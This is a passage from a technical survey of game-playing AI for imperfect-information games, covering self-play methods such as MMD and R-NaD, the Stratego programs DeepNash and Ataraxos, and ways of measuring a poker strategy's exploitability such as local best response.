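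None of the guarantees described above covers this combination. Cutting off distant knowledge can increase exploitability, as the counterexample shows. Stockfish gives each position a single value, calculated as if both players could see the board. Obscuro uses the solver's latest strategy, while the convergence proof covers only the average strategy. It then restricts itself to at most three moves, and to one when its calculation suggests that mixing is unsafe. It also has no strategy for the whole game to serve as a baseline, and even the affine guarantee needs a full-game equilibrium to start from. Its "blueprint" is whatever it computed on the previous move, so Zhang and Sandholm consider it odd to ask whether Obscuro or its blueprint is less exploitable.

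The evidence for Obscuro consists of match results. It scored 85.1 per cent in 1,000 games against the earlier program and won 97 of 100 games against human players rated from 1450 to 2006. It also won 16 games and lost 4 against the top-ranked player. A result this lopsided would have a probability of about 1.2 per cent if the two were equally strong. Because they played only twenty games, the plausible range for Obscuro's true winning rate against this player is wide, roughly 56 to 94 per cent. The player lost the match despite being able to study the first ten games overnight. Obscuro ran on consumer hardware.

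Matches between versions of Obscuro show which departures from theory helped. The full program scored 70.2 per cent against a version that mixed freely among its moves, and 58.0 per cent against one that froze its own play in the more distant positions. Replacing Stockfish with a crude count of pieces and visible squares weakened the program much more, and the full program scored 81.9 per cent against that version. The crude version still beat the earlier program, which used a Stockfish evaluation, scoring 55.0 per cent over 10,000 games. These tests establish that Obscuro is stronger than the opponents it met, but they give no upper limit on what a specially prepared opponent could win.

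### Learned models and re-solving with neural networks

Another way to handle a huge set of hidden states is to learn a small substitute for it. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) describes LAMIR, which does not use the rules of the game during play. LAMIR trains one network to predict what follows from each pair of actions and another to group each player's information sets into a limited number of clusters per public position. It then applies continual re-solving to the clusters, with CFR+ as the solver and a choice of continuations at the depth limit.

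In small versions of Goofspiel and the bidding game Oshi-Zumo, LAMIR with enough clusters was less exploitable than Regularised Nash Dynamics, a self-play method trained for the same length of time. In Goofspiel with 10 to 15 cards, where the common-knowledge set can exceed 10¹⁸ states, LAMIR won between 54 and 80 per cent of games against the same method. The clusters make players forget information, so CFR's convergence proof does not hold in general. It does hold for a class of games that includes Goofspiel but not Battleship, dark chess or Stratego. LAMIR also does not model chance events, so it cannot yet handle poker.

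In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) continue training their program's neural network during play, starting from the current position, instead of building the re-solved part of the game as an explicit tree. A small temporary network represents the opponent's choice between entering that part and taking the alternative payoff, so the training approximates the safe gadget game through sampling alone. Because the alternative payoffs are neural-network estimates, the strict guarantee no longer holds.

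They also prove a limit on the damage for training that penalises distance from a fixed reference strategy, here the blueprint. If the blueprint's exploitability is ε, the weight of the penalty is η and the largest payoff is R, the exploitability after training to convergence on the whole game is at most

ε + R√(4ε/η)

With R = 1 and η = 0.1, a blueprint with ε = 0.0001 can get no worse than about 0.063, but with ε = 0.01 the limit rises to 0.64. The limit is useful only when the blueprint is already very good, and the total can exceed it when the program re-solves single parts separately. Ataraxos, the superhuman Stratego program, restricts the risk more tightly by simulating just one training step per decision, which also restricts what it can gain.

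In small games, the longer training substantially improved weak blueprints and did negligible harm to strong ones. In Battleship, where nobody can compute exploitability, the program won more than 80 per cent of its games against an opponent that did not train further during play.

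## Training by self-play when the game cannot be written down in full

A program that re-solves during play still needs a starting point, such as a blueprint or a network that estimates the value of positions. For the largest games, no solver can produce a blueprint from a table of regrets. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ ways. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that the game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, 10¹⁷⁵ times as many as the tree for Go.

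In such games a neural network replaces the table. It takes in what a player has seen so far and outputs a probability for each legal move. It has no separate entry for each information set, so it has to generalise from positions in its training to new ones. Most current programs train the network with *policy-gradient* methods. The network plays both sides of many games, and the program estimates each move's *advantage*, which is how much better the move did than the strategy's average at that point. The program then adjusts the network's weights to make moves with a positive advantage more likely.

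### Why plain self-play can go round in circles

A simple policy-gradient update for rock-paper-scissors multiplies the probability of each move by exp(ηv) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here v is the move's average payoff against the current strategy, and η is the step size. Suppose η = 1 and the strategy plays rock 40 per cent of the time and the other two moves 30 per cent each. Then v is 0.1 for paper and −0.1 for scissors, so the next strategy is about 39.9 per cent rock, 33.1 per cent paper and 27.1 per cent scissors. The strategy has shifted towards paper, the best response, but is now slightly further from the equilibrium of one third each.

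In rock-paper-scissors, the payoffs always push the strategy at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so every step ends further away from it. Close to the equilibrium, an update with step size η = 1 carries the strategy a twelfth of the way round and about 15 per cent further out. After one lap, the deviation is more than five times as large. Smaller steps only slow this down, because the deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + η²/3) per update. Eventually the strategy plays almost only rock, then almost only paper, then almost only scissors, and an opponent who knows where it is in this cycle wins nearly every game.

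Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, add that some self-play methods can't represent a mixed strategy. Methods that learn a value for each move and pick the best one always return a single move, which in rock-paper-scissors is as exploitable as a strategy can be.

### Training against a population

*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, replaces the current opponent with the average of all earlier ones. In each iteration the program computes a best response to that average and then includes it in the average. To play the average strategy, a player picks one of the included strategies at random before the game and follows it to the end. In two-player zero-sum games the exploitability of this average converges to zero, but often slowly. On a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, Rudolph and colleagues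 ran 512 iterations with exact best responses and reached an exploitability of 0.10, on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Discounted CFR reached 0.0004 in the same number of iterations.

*Neural fictitious self-play* (NFSP, 2016) trains two networks. One learns an approximate best response by reinforcement learning, and the other imitates the average of the first network's past play.

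*Double oracle* (2003) also collects best responses, but it weights them by exactly solving a small game in which each player picks one strategy from the collection. It then computes the next best response to that solution. In rock-paper-scissors, a collection that starts with "always rock" gains "always paper" and then "always scissors", and the solution of the small game is then the equilibrium. Larger games can need far more strategies, and Zhang and Sandholm proved exponential lower bounds for the method in 2024. The neural version of double oracle is *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO, 2017). AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained against a related but more elaborate pool that included agents trained to find weaknesses in the others.

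All these methods share a large expense, since each new best response is a complete reinforcement-learning problem.

### Neural versions of CFR

CFR converges faster than fictitious play or double oracle, so several groups have trained networks to predict its regrets. Sampling makes these networks hard to train. If a program follows one line of play per game, it has to divide what it observes by the probability of having sampled that line, or its estimates will be wrong on average. If a game has 20 decisions and the program sampled each move with probability 1/3, it multiplies what it observes by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Most games then contribute nothing to a given estimate and a few contribute enormous numbers, and networks learn poorly from such data.

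ESCHER (2023) avoids importance-sampling weights by learning the value of each game state and computing regrets from those values. But it has to collect its data by playing uniformly random moves, so many of its training games reach positions that seldom arise in good play.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Regularisation leaves the opponent alone and changes what the player tries to maximise. *Magnetic mirror descent* (MMD), which Samuel Sokota and colleagues published in 2023, chooses the next strategy at an information set by

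πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of [ Σ_a π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ) ]

where q(a) is the value of action a and πₜ is the current strategy. KL(π, ρ) = Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) measures how far π is from ρ, and is zero when they are equal. Each term has a separate job:

- Σ_a π(a) q(a) is the expected payoff, which favours the better actions.
- −α KL(π, ρ) pulls the strategy towards a fixed reference ρ, the "magnet". If ρ is uniform, this works as an entropy bonus of weight α.
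- −(1/η) KL(π, πₜ) keeps the new strategy close to the current one, so a small η means small steps.

The maximisation has an exact solution when the program stores the strategy in a table:

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [ πₜ(a) · exp(η q(a)) · ρ(a)^(αη) ]^(1/(1 + αη))

With α = 0 this is the update that spirals outwards in rock-paper-scissors. With a uniform magnet, each step near the equilibrium multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + η²/3)/(1 + αη). At η = 1 and α = 0.2 this factor is 0.96, so the strategy spirals inwards and halves its distance about every 18 updates. At α = 0.1 the factor is 1.05 and the strategy still spirals outwards. Weak regularisation works only with small steps, so α = 0.1 is enough if η also falls to 0.1, but each update then closes less than 1 per cent of the distance.

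### Why the regularisation has to shrink

A uniform magnet causes no error in rock-paper-scissors because the equilibrium is also uniform. In other games it leads to a *quantal response equilibrium*, a softened equilibrium in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(payoff/α), so bad actions become rare but never disappear. Holeček and Lisý (2026) point out in *NashDreamer* that MMD is guaranteed to converge only to this softened equilibrium, which leaves some exploitability however long the program trains.

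When scissors count double in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is 40 per cent rock, 40 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors. With α = 1, the softened equilibrium is 43, 31 and 27 per cent, and an opponent who always plays rock wins 0.23 points per game against it. A smaller α reduces this loss. In a game where players choose once and simultaneously among |A| actions, exploitability at the softened equilibrium is at most α ln|A|, because no other strategy can gain more in payoff than it loses in entropy bonus. When the program lowers α during training, it must also lower η to keep the strategy from spiralling outwards.

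*Regularised Nash Dynamics* (R-NaD), which appeared in 2021, uses the other remedy mentioned earlier, keeping the weight fixed and repeatedly moving the reference to the latest solution. In the example with α = 1, the best opponent wins 0.23 against the first solution, 0.08 against the second and 0.11 against the third. Exploitability can rise between rounds, but each solution is closer to the true equilibrium in KL divergence than the one before.

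### What the proofs cover

| Method | What converges when every information set has its own entry | Neural version |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | average strategy, to a Nash equilibrium | NFSP |
| Double oracle | solution of the small game, to a Nash equilibrium | PSRO |
| CFR | average strategy, to a Nash equilibrium | ESCHER and others |
| R-NaD | current strategy, to a Nash equilibrium | R-NaD |
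| MMD with fixed α | current strategy, to a softened equilibrium | MMD |

These results apply to the tabular versions of the methods. A neural network uses the same weights for all positions, so an update that improves play in one position also changes play in others. The values q(a) are noisy estimates from sampled games, and the "best responses" in NFSP and PSRO are approximate because training is limited. No theorem bounds the exploitability of any of the trained networks described below. A guarantee for the tabular version is a reason to try a method, but experiments are needed to measure how well the network plays.

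### Seven algorithms with exact errors

Experiments used to be hard to interpret because researchers could either measure exploitability exactly in tiny games, where a network only has to memorise a few situations, or play programs against each other in large ones, where A may beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with 6 to 27 million information sets.

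One of the five games is liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are "phantom" tic-tac-toe and "dark" Hex, each under two sets of rules. Both games hide the opponent's moves. In Hex, played here on a 3 × 3 board, each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A player who picks an occupied cell chooses again under the standard rules and loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules.

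The team suspected that ordinary policy-gradient methods had an undeserved reputation for failing in games with hidden information. The most widely used is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits each update by ignoring any further gain once a move's probability has changed by more than a set ratio. PPG, a variant, trains its value estimates in a separate phase. Both usually include an entropy bonus, so they contain rough equivalents of all three terms in MMD. The team compared PPO, PPG and MMD with NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD.

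For each combination of game and algorithm, the team tried 50 sets of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), three times each, for 10 million steps. They then ran the five best sets ten more times with fresh random seeds, so that the result would not depend on a lucky first run. The experiments took 7,000 runs and more than 345,000 processor hours.

None of the four other methods outperformed the generic methods, which performed about equally well. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. R-NaD and NFSP came close in some cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly except in dark Hex, where some runs found an exact equilibrium. The first player can win that game every time without randomising, which may explain why a method built on best responses succeeded.

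Rudolph and colleagues found the same pattern in matches between the trained programs. The table gives MMD's average result per game against three of the rivals, with each side moving first half the time. PPO and PPG were within 0.03 of MMD in every game.

| Game | Information sets | MMD against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 15.7 million | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
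| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Abrupt dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The entropy weight explains much of why earlier papers reported poor results for PPO. On average the best weights were between 0.05 and 0.2, but seven popular software libraries set the default between 0 and 0.01. Researchers who ran PPO with its defaults as a baseline were therefore running something close to plain self-play.

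The authors acknowledge several limits to this result. Four of the five games are much alike. The authors tested only one version each of the fictitious-play, double-oracle and CFR approaches, although dozens of versions exist, especially of PSRO. These approaches may do better with settings outside the range they searched. All the runs stopped at 10 million steps, and preliminary experiments suggested that every algorithm would have kept improving.

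The search also did not treat all methods quite equally. Most settings started from published defaults, but the entropy weight for the policy-gradient methods started at 0.05, taken from earlier work on MMD whose lead author is also an author of this study. The search range did include the usual 0.01, and the team released its code so that supporters of other methods can try to do better. The study provides good evidence that any comparison should include a well-tuned PPO, but weaker evidence that the more specialised methods are inferior in general.

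The rivals' low ranking also doesn't mean that the winners were close to equilibrium. Opponents trained against the team's implementation of MMD won about 0.14 per game in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex, and a perfect opponent might win more. The corresponding figures for tabular discounted CFR were 0.0004 and 0.001 after 512 iterations. When a game fits in memory, a tabular solver is therefore still better by a factor of hundreds.

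### DeepNash and Ataraxos

DeepNash, which DeepMind presented in 2022, was the first program to play Stratego at the level of strong human players. It learned through self-play with R-NaD and did little search during play. On the online platform Gravon, it won 42 of its 50 counted games, and DeepMind (2022) reported an all-time top-three ranking there. But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most players had left Gravon by then and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

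Ataraxos, the program that Sokota and colleagues built, uses the MMD approach and lowers both the regularisation and the learning rate over the course of training. Reducing the regularisation too slowly left the program underdeveloped. Reducing it too fast brought quick early gains, but the strategy lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

Ataraxos uses one network to arrange its pieces and another to move them. A third, the belief network, learns from finished self-play games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from the belief network, plays out the candidate moves with its own strategy on both sides, and averages the predicted outcomes. It then applies one more MMD update to this decision alone. The update can be larger than those in training because it doesn't change the strategy at any other position.

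Search raised the program's Elo rating (the scale used in chess) from 2095 to 2218. Without the term that keeps the updated strategy close to the network's, the rating fell to 1733, because the search adapted its moves to quirks of its own network that other opponents do not share.

In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him. He had three weeks to study it between games, and earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fixed fee. If the games had been independent and the players equally strong, the probability of a record this good would have been about 0.00026. The games were not independent, since Niemeijer could change his approach, but that should have helped him. Visitors to the world championship that August lost 38 of 40 games against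 the program.

Training Ataraxos used 16 graphics processors for a week and 4 more for four days, which would cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million to train, relying on one of its developers' memory of how long the run took. Cheaper hardware and faster code account for only part of the saving, because Ataraxos also needed about a thirtieth as many self-play games as DeepNash.

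These matches measured how well the program plays against strong people who can look for its weaknesses. As with Obscuro, they don't measure exploitability, which nobody can compute exactly for a game of this size. Twenty games is also a small number for finding a weakness when the program draws a new random setup each time.

Longer series in Barrage, a version with eight pieces per side, provide a little more evidence. Niemeijer, then ranked first, played 50 games against the network without search, winning 21, losing 26 and drawing 3. He then played 50 against the full program, which used the same setups, and won 14, lost 31 and drew 5. His familiarity with the setups did not make up for the program's better moves, but he had played only a hundred games, and a program trained specifically to beat it could have played millions.

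### The same recipe in a real-time game

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand armies across a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells, moving simultaneously every half second. Each player sees only their own territory and the cells next to it, and wins by capturing the other's base. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play the game using PPO with an entropy bonus. The network played only against its current self, without a pool of past opponents or games by human players, and received a reward only for winning or losing. Because random play almost never captures a distant base, the bases started two to six cells apart in training, and the distance was gradually increased.

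After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program played on the public ladder for two months. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The same version played throughout, so regular opponents had many chances to learn its habits. As with Ataraxos, the evidence is match results, not a measurement of exploitability.

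The theory doesn't cover some of the techniques that worked. The deployed network used a running average of its weights over roughly the last thousand training iterations. From iteration 4,000 on, this average was stronger than the latest version at every checkpoint, by a mean of 65 Elo points. Ataraxos's developers also found the averaged weights as good or better. The classical theorems concern averages of strategies, not of network weights, so they don't explain the gain. Straka and colleagues also left out the MMD term that penalises distance from the previous strategy, relying on PPO's own limit on each update, and training remained stable. They tried three combinations of schedules for reducing the learning rate and the entropy weight and found little difference, which suggests that the exact shape of the schedule matters less than how far the values fall.

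Both programs depend on a fast simulator. Ataraxos trained on 163 million games, and Straka and colleagues' simulator runs up to 43 million game turns per second. When real interactions are slow or expensive, Holeček and Lisý's system first learns a model of the game from a limited number of real games, then trains a strategy inside the model with R-NaD or MMD. The model needs both players' actions as input. In a test on a modified rock-paper-scissors, a model given only one player's moves became less accurate with training, because it could not separate the rules from the opponent's habits. In five small games, the system learned faster than direct self-play early in training. The system's guarantee of reaching an equilibrium assumes an idealised model of the game.

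## Measuring how exploitable a strategy is

Unlike a match result, which depends on the opponents a program happened to meet, exploitability depends on the best response, the opposing strategy that would do best against the program. Every way of measuring exploitability therefore starts from a best response. Researchers compute it exactly when the game is small enough. In larger games they approximate it, which gives a lower bound on exploitability, or they prove an upper bound.

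### A best response by hand

The earlier example of a second player in Kuhn poker who calls correctly but never bluffs shows how the calculation works. After a pass, this player bets only with the king. Facing a bet, the player folds the jack, calls with the queen one time in three and always calls with the king. The first player knows this strategy and looks for the best reply to it.

The table gives the first player's result for each course of betting and each card. Each entry is the sum of the chips won or lost against the opponent's two possible cards, weighted by how often the opponent plays that way with each. For example, when the first player bets the king and the opponent folds, the entry is 5/3, because the jack always folds (1 chip) and the queen folds two times in three (2/3 of a chip). The six deals are equally likely, so the factor of 1/6 can be applied at the end.

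| Betting | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass, pass | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| pass, bet, fold | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| pass, bet, call | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total for passing, with the better reply to a bet | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| bet, fold | 2/3 | 1 | 5/3 |
| bet, call | −8/3 | −2 | 2/3 |
| Total for betting | −2 | −1 | 7/3 |

The first player's best response bets the king, passes with the queen and folds the queen to a bet. With the jack, betting and passing do equally well. The totals are −2 for the jack, 0 for the queen and 7/3 for the king, which add up to 1/3. Dividing by the six possible deals gives +1/18 of a chip per hand. In equilibrium the first player gets −1/18, so the second player does 1/9 of a chip per hand worse without the bluffs.

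The whole gain comes from the hands in which the first player holds the queen. Against an equilibrium opponent, the queen's total would be −2/3, because a bet might be a bluff. This opponent bets only with the king, so the first player can fold the queen to a bet without ever giving up a winning hand.

A first player using an equilibrium strategy gains none of this and still gets −1/18, so playing against even an exact equilibrium strategy is not a good way to measure exploitability.

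### One pair of strategies, three figures

Papers report the same losses as different numbers. Suppose, for example, that the first player also stops bluffing. It bets every king, passes with everything else, and calls with two-thirds of its queens. The second player's best reply is to fold every queen to a bet, which wins 1/9 of a chip per hand, compared with a game value of 1/18. Relative to the game value, the first player's flaw therefore loses 1/18 of a chip per hand and the second player's loses 1/9.

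| Convention | Calculation | Chips per hand | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1/18 + 1/9 | 1/6 | NashConv |
| Average | half of the sum | 1/12 | exploitability |
| Maximum | the larger loss | 1/9 | the ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium |

Poker researchers prefer the average of the losses in the two seats because players swap seats after every hand. A program that always folds loses 1,000 mbb/g as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, so its exploitability is 750. Timbers and colleagues define all three quantities but report the sum in their results, which is 1.50 big blinds for the same program.

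Even a single paper can mix conventions. Rudolph and colleagues halve the sum when they define exploitability, but the formula in their software appendix does not. The range of possible payoffs sometimes shows which convention a figure follows. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, no average can exceed 1, so the 1.56 that Timbers and colleagues report for uniformly random play in liar's dice must be a sum.

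Units vary too. Poker players often count big blinds per hundred hands, and one of those equals 10 mbb/g.

### Exact measurement

The calculation for Kuhn poker works in any game that a computer can traverse once. For one seat, the conventional method has three steps:

1. Walk down the tree of the responding player's information sets. At each one, carry along the probability that chance and the opponent's strategy lead to each of the game states it contains.
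2. At the end of a game, multiply each state's payoff by its probability and add up the results.
3. On the way back up, keep the highest value at the responding player's own decisions. At chance events and the opponent's decisions, add the values of the branches.

The value computed at the root of the game tree is what a best response earns. A second traversal, for the other player, gives the other term in the sum.

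Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states, so a program that examined three billion a second would need about ten years. In 2011 Johanson and colleagues cut the time to about a day with four changes that keep the answer exact.

The most important was to walk the *public tree*, which has one node for each situation as it appears to someone who sees no private cards. The Kuhn table is already arranged this way, with a row for each public betting sequence and the entries for the three cards side by side. In hold'em, up to 1,326 private hands share a public situation. The opponent cannot tell which of them the responding player holds, so it acts with the same probabilities against all of them. The program can then look up the opponent's strategy once instead of 1,326 times, which matters when the strategy fills many gigabytes on a disk. The team estimated a 110-fold gain.

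Their second change speeds up the showdown. Comparing every hand with every opposing hand takes n² steps for n hands. If the program sorts the hands by strength first, it can go through them from weakest to strongest and keep running totals of the probability that the opponent holds something weaker, equal or stronger. That takes about n steps. Because two players cannot hold the same card, the program subtracts the opposing hands that contain either of the player's own cards, then adds back the one hand that contains both, which it has subtracted twice. In hold'em this is 7.7 times faster than comparing all pairs.

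The other two changes use the structure of the game. Treating suits as interchangeable makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller, provided the strategy being tested also treats them that way. The tree also splits after the first betting round into 24,570 parts that can be processed in parallel, each taking about four and a half minutes. The whole calculation takes 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72.

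With this method the team could check the 2010 computer poker competition against exact figures:

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (first version) | −3 ± 2 | 135.4 |
| Hyperborean (second version) | −1 ± 4 | 141.4 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237.3 |
| Rockhopper | | 300.0 |
| GS6 | −37 ± 6 | 318.5 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399.4 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 421.9 |

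Rockhopper ranked first of the seven programs, yet a perfect opponent could win more than twice as much from it as from Hyperborean. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by only 9 thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), but was nearly the most exploitable program on the list. PULPO's designers had chosen a strategy without randomness to win more from weak opponents, and it won the competition's event for total winnings.

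For other games, researchers long measured exploitability only when the game tree was tiny. Among the earlier neural-network papers that Rudolph and colleagues list, the largest game with an exact exploitability figure was a version of liar's dice with 24,576 information sets. Their software, exp-a-spiel, computes exact exploitability for the five far larger games in their comparison of algorithms.

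Exp-a-spiel uses the sequence form, which for these games is roughly a thousand times more compact than the tree. It represents the two strategies as vectors x and y, which list the probabilities of each player's own sequences of actions. The first player's expected payoff is xᵀAy, where the matrix A holds the payoffs. The product Ay gives the payoff of each of the first player's sequences against y, and the program finds the best response by working backwards through the information sets and keeping the best action at each. A is too large to store, so the program generates its entries as needed. In the four board games, it plays out the 81 possible pairs of opening moves and divides them among processor threads.

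One measurement takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the game and the machine. On a 24-core processor, it took 11 seconds for liar's dice, 27 for both kinds of phantom tic-tac-toe, and 47 for both kinds of dark Hex. OpenSpiel, the standard research library, ran out of memory on all five games with 256 gigabytes available.

In rare cases, measuring exploitability does not require computing a best response. Rudolph and colleagues wrote down a strategy for the first player in standard 3 × 3 dark Hex and computed that it wins with certainty against an opponent that moves at random. Since a random opponent has a positive probability of playing any possible sequence of moves, the strategy must also win against every other opponent.

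### Lower bounds and local best response

The game tree of full no-limit hold'em is too large for any computer to traverse, but a strategy's exploitability can still be bounded from below. No legal opponent, playing both seats equally often, can win more on average than a best response. The average winnings of any opponent that beats the strategy are therefore a lower bound on its exploitability, subject to sampling error. A good lower bound requires an opponent that uses its knowledge of the strategy well.

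Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built such an opponent with very little machinery. Their method, *local best response* (LBR), has access to the tested strategy's probabilities but not to its cards. It plays ordinary hands as follows:

1. At the start, it treats every private hand that doesn't conflict with its own cards as equally likely for the opponent.
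2. After each opponent action, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the strategy takes this action with that hand, and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives the opponent's exact range, without any grouping of hands.
3. On its own turn, it values each action on the assumption that nobody will bet again. To do so it deals out all possible remaining shared cards and computes its chance of winning against the range.
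4. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if no value is positive.

Let P be the pot, c the amount needed to call and w the chance of winning. For a raise of a chips, let f be the probability that the opponent folds and w′ the chance of winning against the hands that do not fold. The values are

call: wP − (1 − w)c

raise by a: fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a)]

Suppose that the pot is 100, there is nothing to call, and LBR wins 40 per cent of the time. Checking is then worth 40. If a bet of 100 makes the opponent fold half its hands, and LBR beats the rest only 20 per cent of the time, the bet is worth 50 + 0.5 × (40 − 80) = 30, so LBR checks. If the opponent folded 70 per cent of its hands and LBR still beat the rest 20 per cent of the time, the bet would be worth 58 and LBR would bluff.

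Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the annual computer poker competition and a fifth that does not group hands but allows only pot-sized and all-in bets. The fifth played with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200. Each table entry gives LBR's winnings in mbb/g over 100,000 hands, with 95 per cent intervals of at most ±152. In entries marked "from round 3", LBR only checked or called in the first two rounds.

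| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | No grouping of hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, from round 3 | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Also 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| Also 56 bet sizes, from round 3 | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

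With 97.5 per cent confidence, each of the four competition programs was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/g, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g. In the 2016 competition, the winning margin in every match among the top three was less than 24 mbb/g.

Giving LBR more options often made it do worse, which could never happen to a true best response, because LBR looks only one action ahead. Against a program that always calls, the best plan is to wait for all the cards and then bet everything with the better hand, which wins about 50 big blinds per hand when 200 are at stake. LBR instead bets everything as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, and wins 34. When it has to wait until the third round to bet, it wins 49. A tester should therefore run LBR under several restrictions and report the highest result, since each result is a valid lower bound on exploitability.

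The program that grouped no hands shows how loose the bound can be. Lisý and Bowling computed a full best response to it within its own bet sizes, and that response won 90 mbb/g. LBR lost 536 mbb/g when restricted to the same sizes. When LBR could use bets that the program's strategy did not include, it won 2,403 mbb/g, and it still won 1,849 with only seven options. Randomising how the program translated unfamiliar bets only reduced its loss to 1,981 ± 224.

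*Search in Imperfect Information Games* treats the LBR results as evidence that bet translation is the weakness of abstraction-based programs. That explanation fits the program with ungrouped hands. For the competition programs, Lisý and Bowling attribute more of the weakness to card grouping. The table supports them, because pot-sized and all-in bets alone won most of the money, and those programs almost always allow for these bets.

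LBR takes little computation if the strategy's probabilities can be computed quickly. For each bet size it considers, it needs the probabilities of the strategy's responses with every possible hand. Programs that re-solve during play compute these for all hands at once, so testing them with n bet sizes takes about n + 1 times as long as ordinary play.

### DeepStack and later programs

*DeepStack* (2017) reports that LBR, run with a variety of bet sizes, lost by more than 350 mbb/g to DeepStack, the program that re-solves at every decision. The paper lists the result as 0 and notes that LBR found no positive lower bound, so the 0 is not a measured exploitability. According to the paper, DeepStack may be much harder to exploit than its predecessors, or finding its weaknesses may take a deeper search.

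LBR also lost heavily to the program that lost 90 to a full best response. DeepStack avoids one of that program's flaws, since it starts each solve from the actual pot and needs no translation. The test is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the glaring errors of the older programs, but it can't show whether a perfect opponent would win 5 mbb/g from DeepStack or 500.

Later evidence is similar. In *OpenHoldem*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) used self-play and a modified version of PPO to train a hold'em network that plays without search. LBR lost to it by about 336 mbb/g over 40,000 hands, but they note that this does not prove the program flawless. Modicum also beat restricted versions of LBR, which is the same kind of evidence.

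These figures come from hands that were played, so they partly reflect luck. A technique called AIVAT subtracts an estimate of how much the cards and the known strategy's random choices favoured one side, without changing the expected result. In DeepStack's matches against professionals, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85 per cent, which is equivalent to playing about 44 times as many hands. *OpenHoldem* recommends combining AIVAT with LBR.

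### Learning a best response

LBR assumes that nobody bets again, which makes sense only in poker. Timbers and colleagues instead trained a policy to play against the fixed strategy. Once one player's strategy is fixed, it is part of the environment, so the other player faces an ordinary single-player learning problem. The best policy in that environment is the best response, and a partly trained policy still gives a lower bound on exploitability.

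*Approximate best response* combines a neural network with tree search. Before each simulated line of play, it draws a hidden state from the exact range that the opponent's past actions imply. The network suggests moves and estimates the value of positions. After each game, it is trained to better predict the moves the search favoured and the game's result. The search never uses the opponent's real cards. If it did, its winnings could exceed those of any legal player and would no longer be a lower bound on exploitability.

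In Leduc hold'em and liar's dice, which are small enough to compute an exact best response for comparison, the neural version found between 86 and 97 per cent of the available winnings. The researchers then tried it against three simple strategies in heads-up hold'em. The exact figures are sums over both seats, in big blinds per hand.

| Strategy under test | Exact | Learned response found | LBR found |
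|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always call | 2.33 | 69% | 99.1% |
| Random legal action | 8.80 | 98.9% | 64.6% |

(The text of the paper describes the game as no-limit and the heading of its table says limit. The figure for always calling is twice the 1,163 mbb/g that Johanson and colleagues computed for limit hold'em.)

LBR nearly reaches the maximum against a player who always calls because that is the behaviour it assumes. Against random play it misses a third of the winnings, since a good reply has to plan several actions ahead. The learned response does better than LBR against random play but worse against a player who always calls, so it makes sense to run both and keep the larger result.

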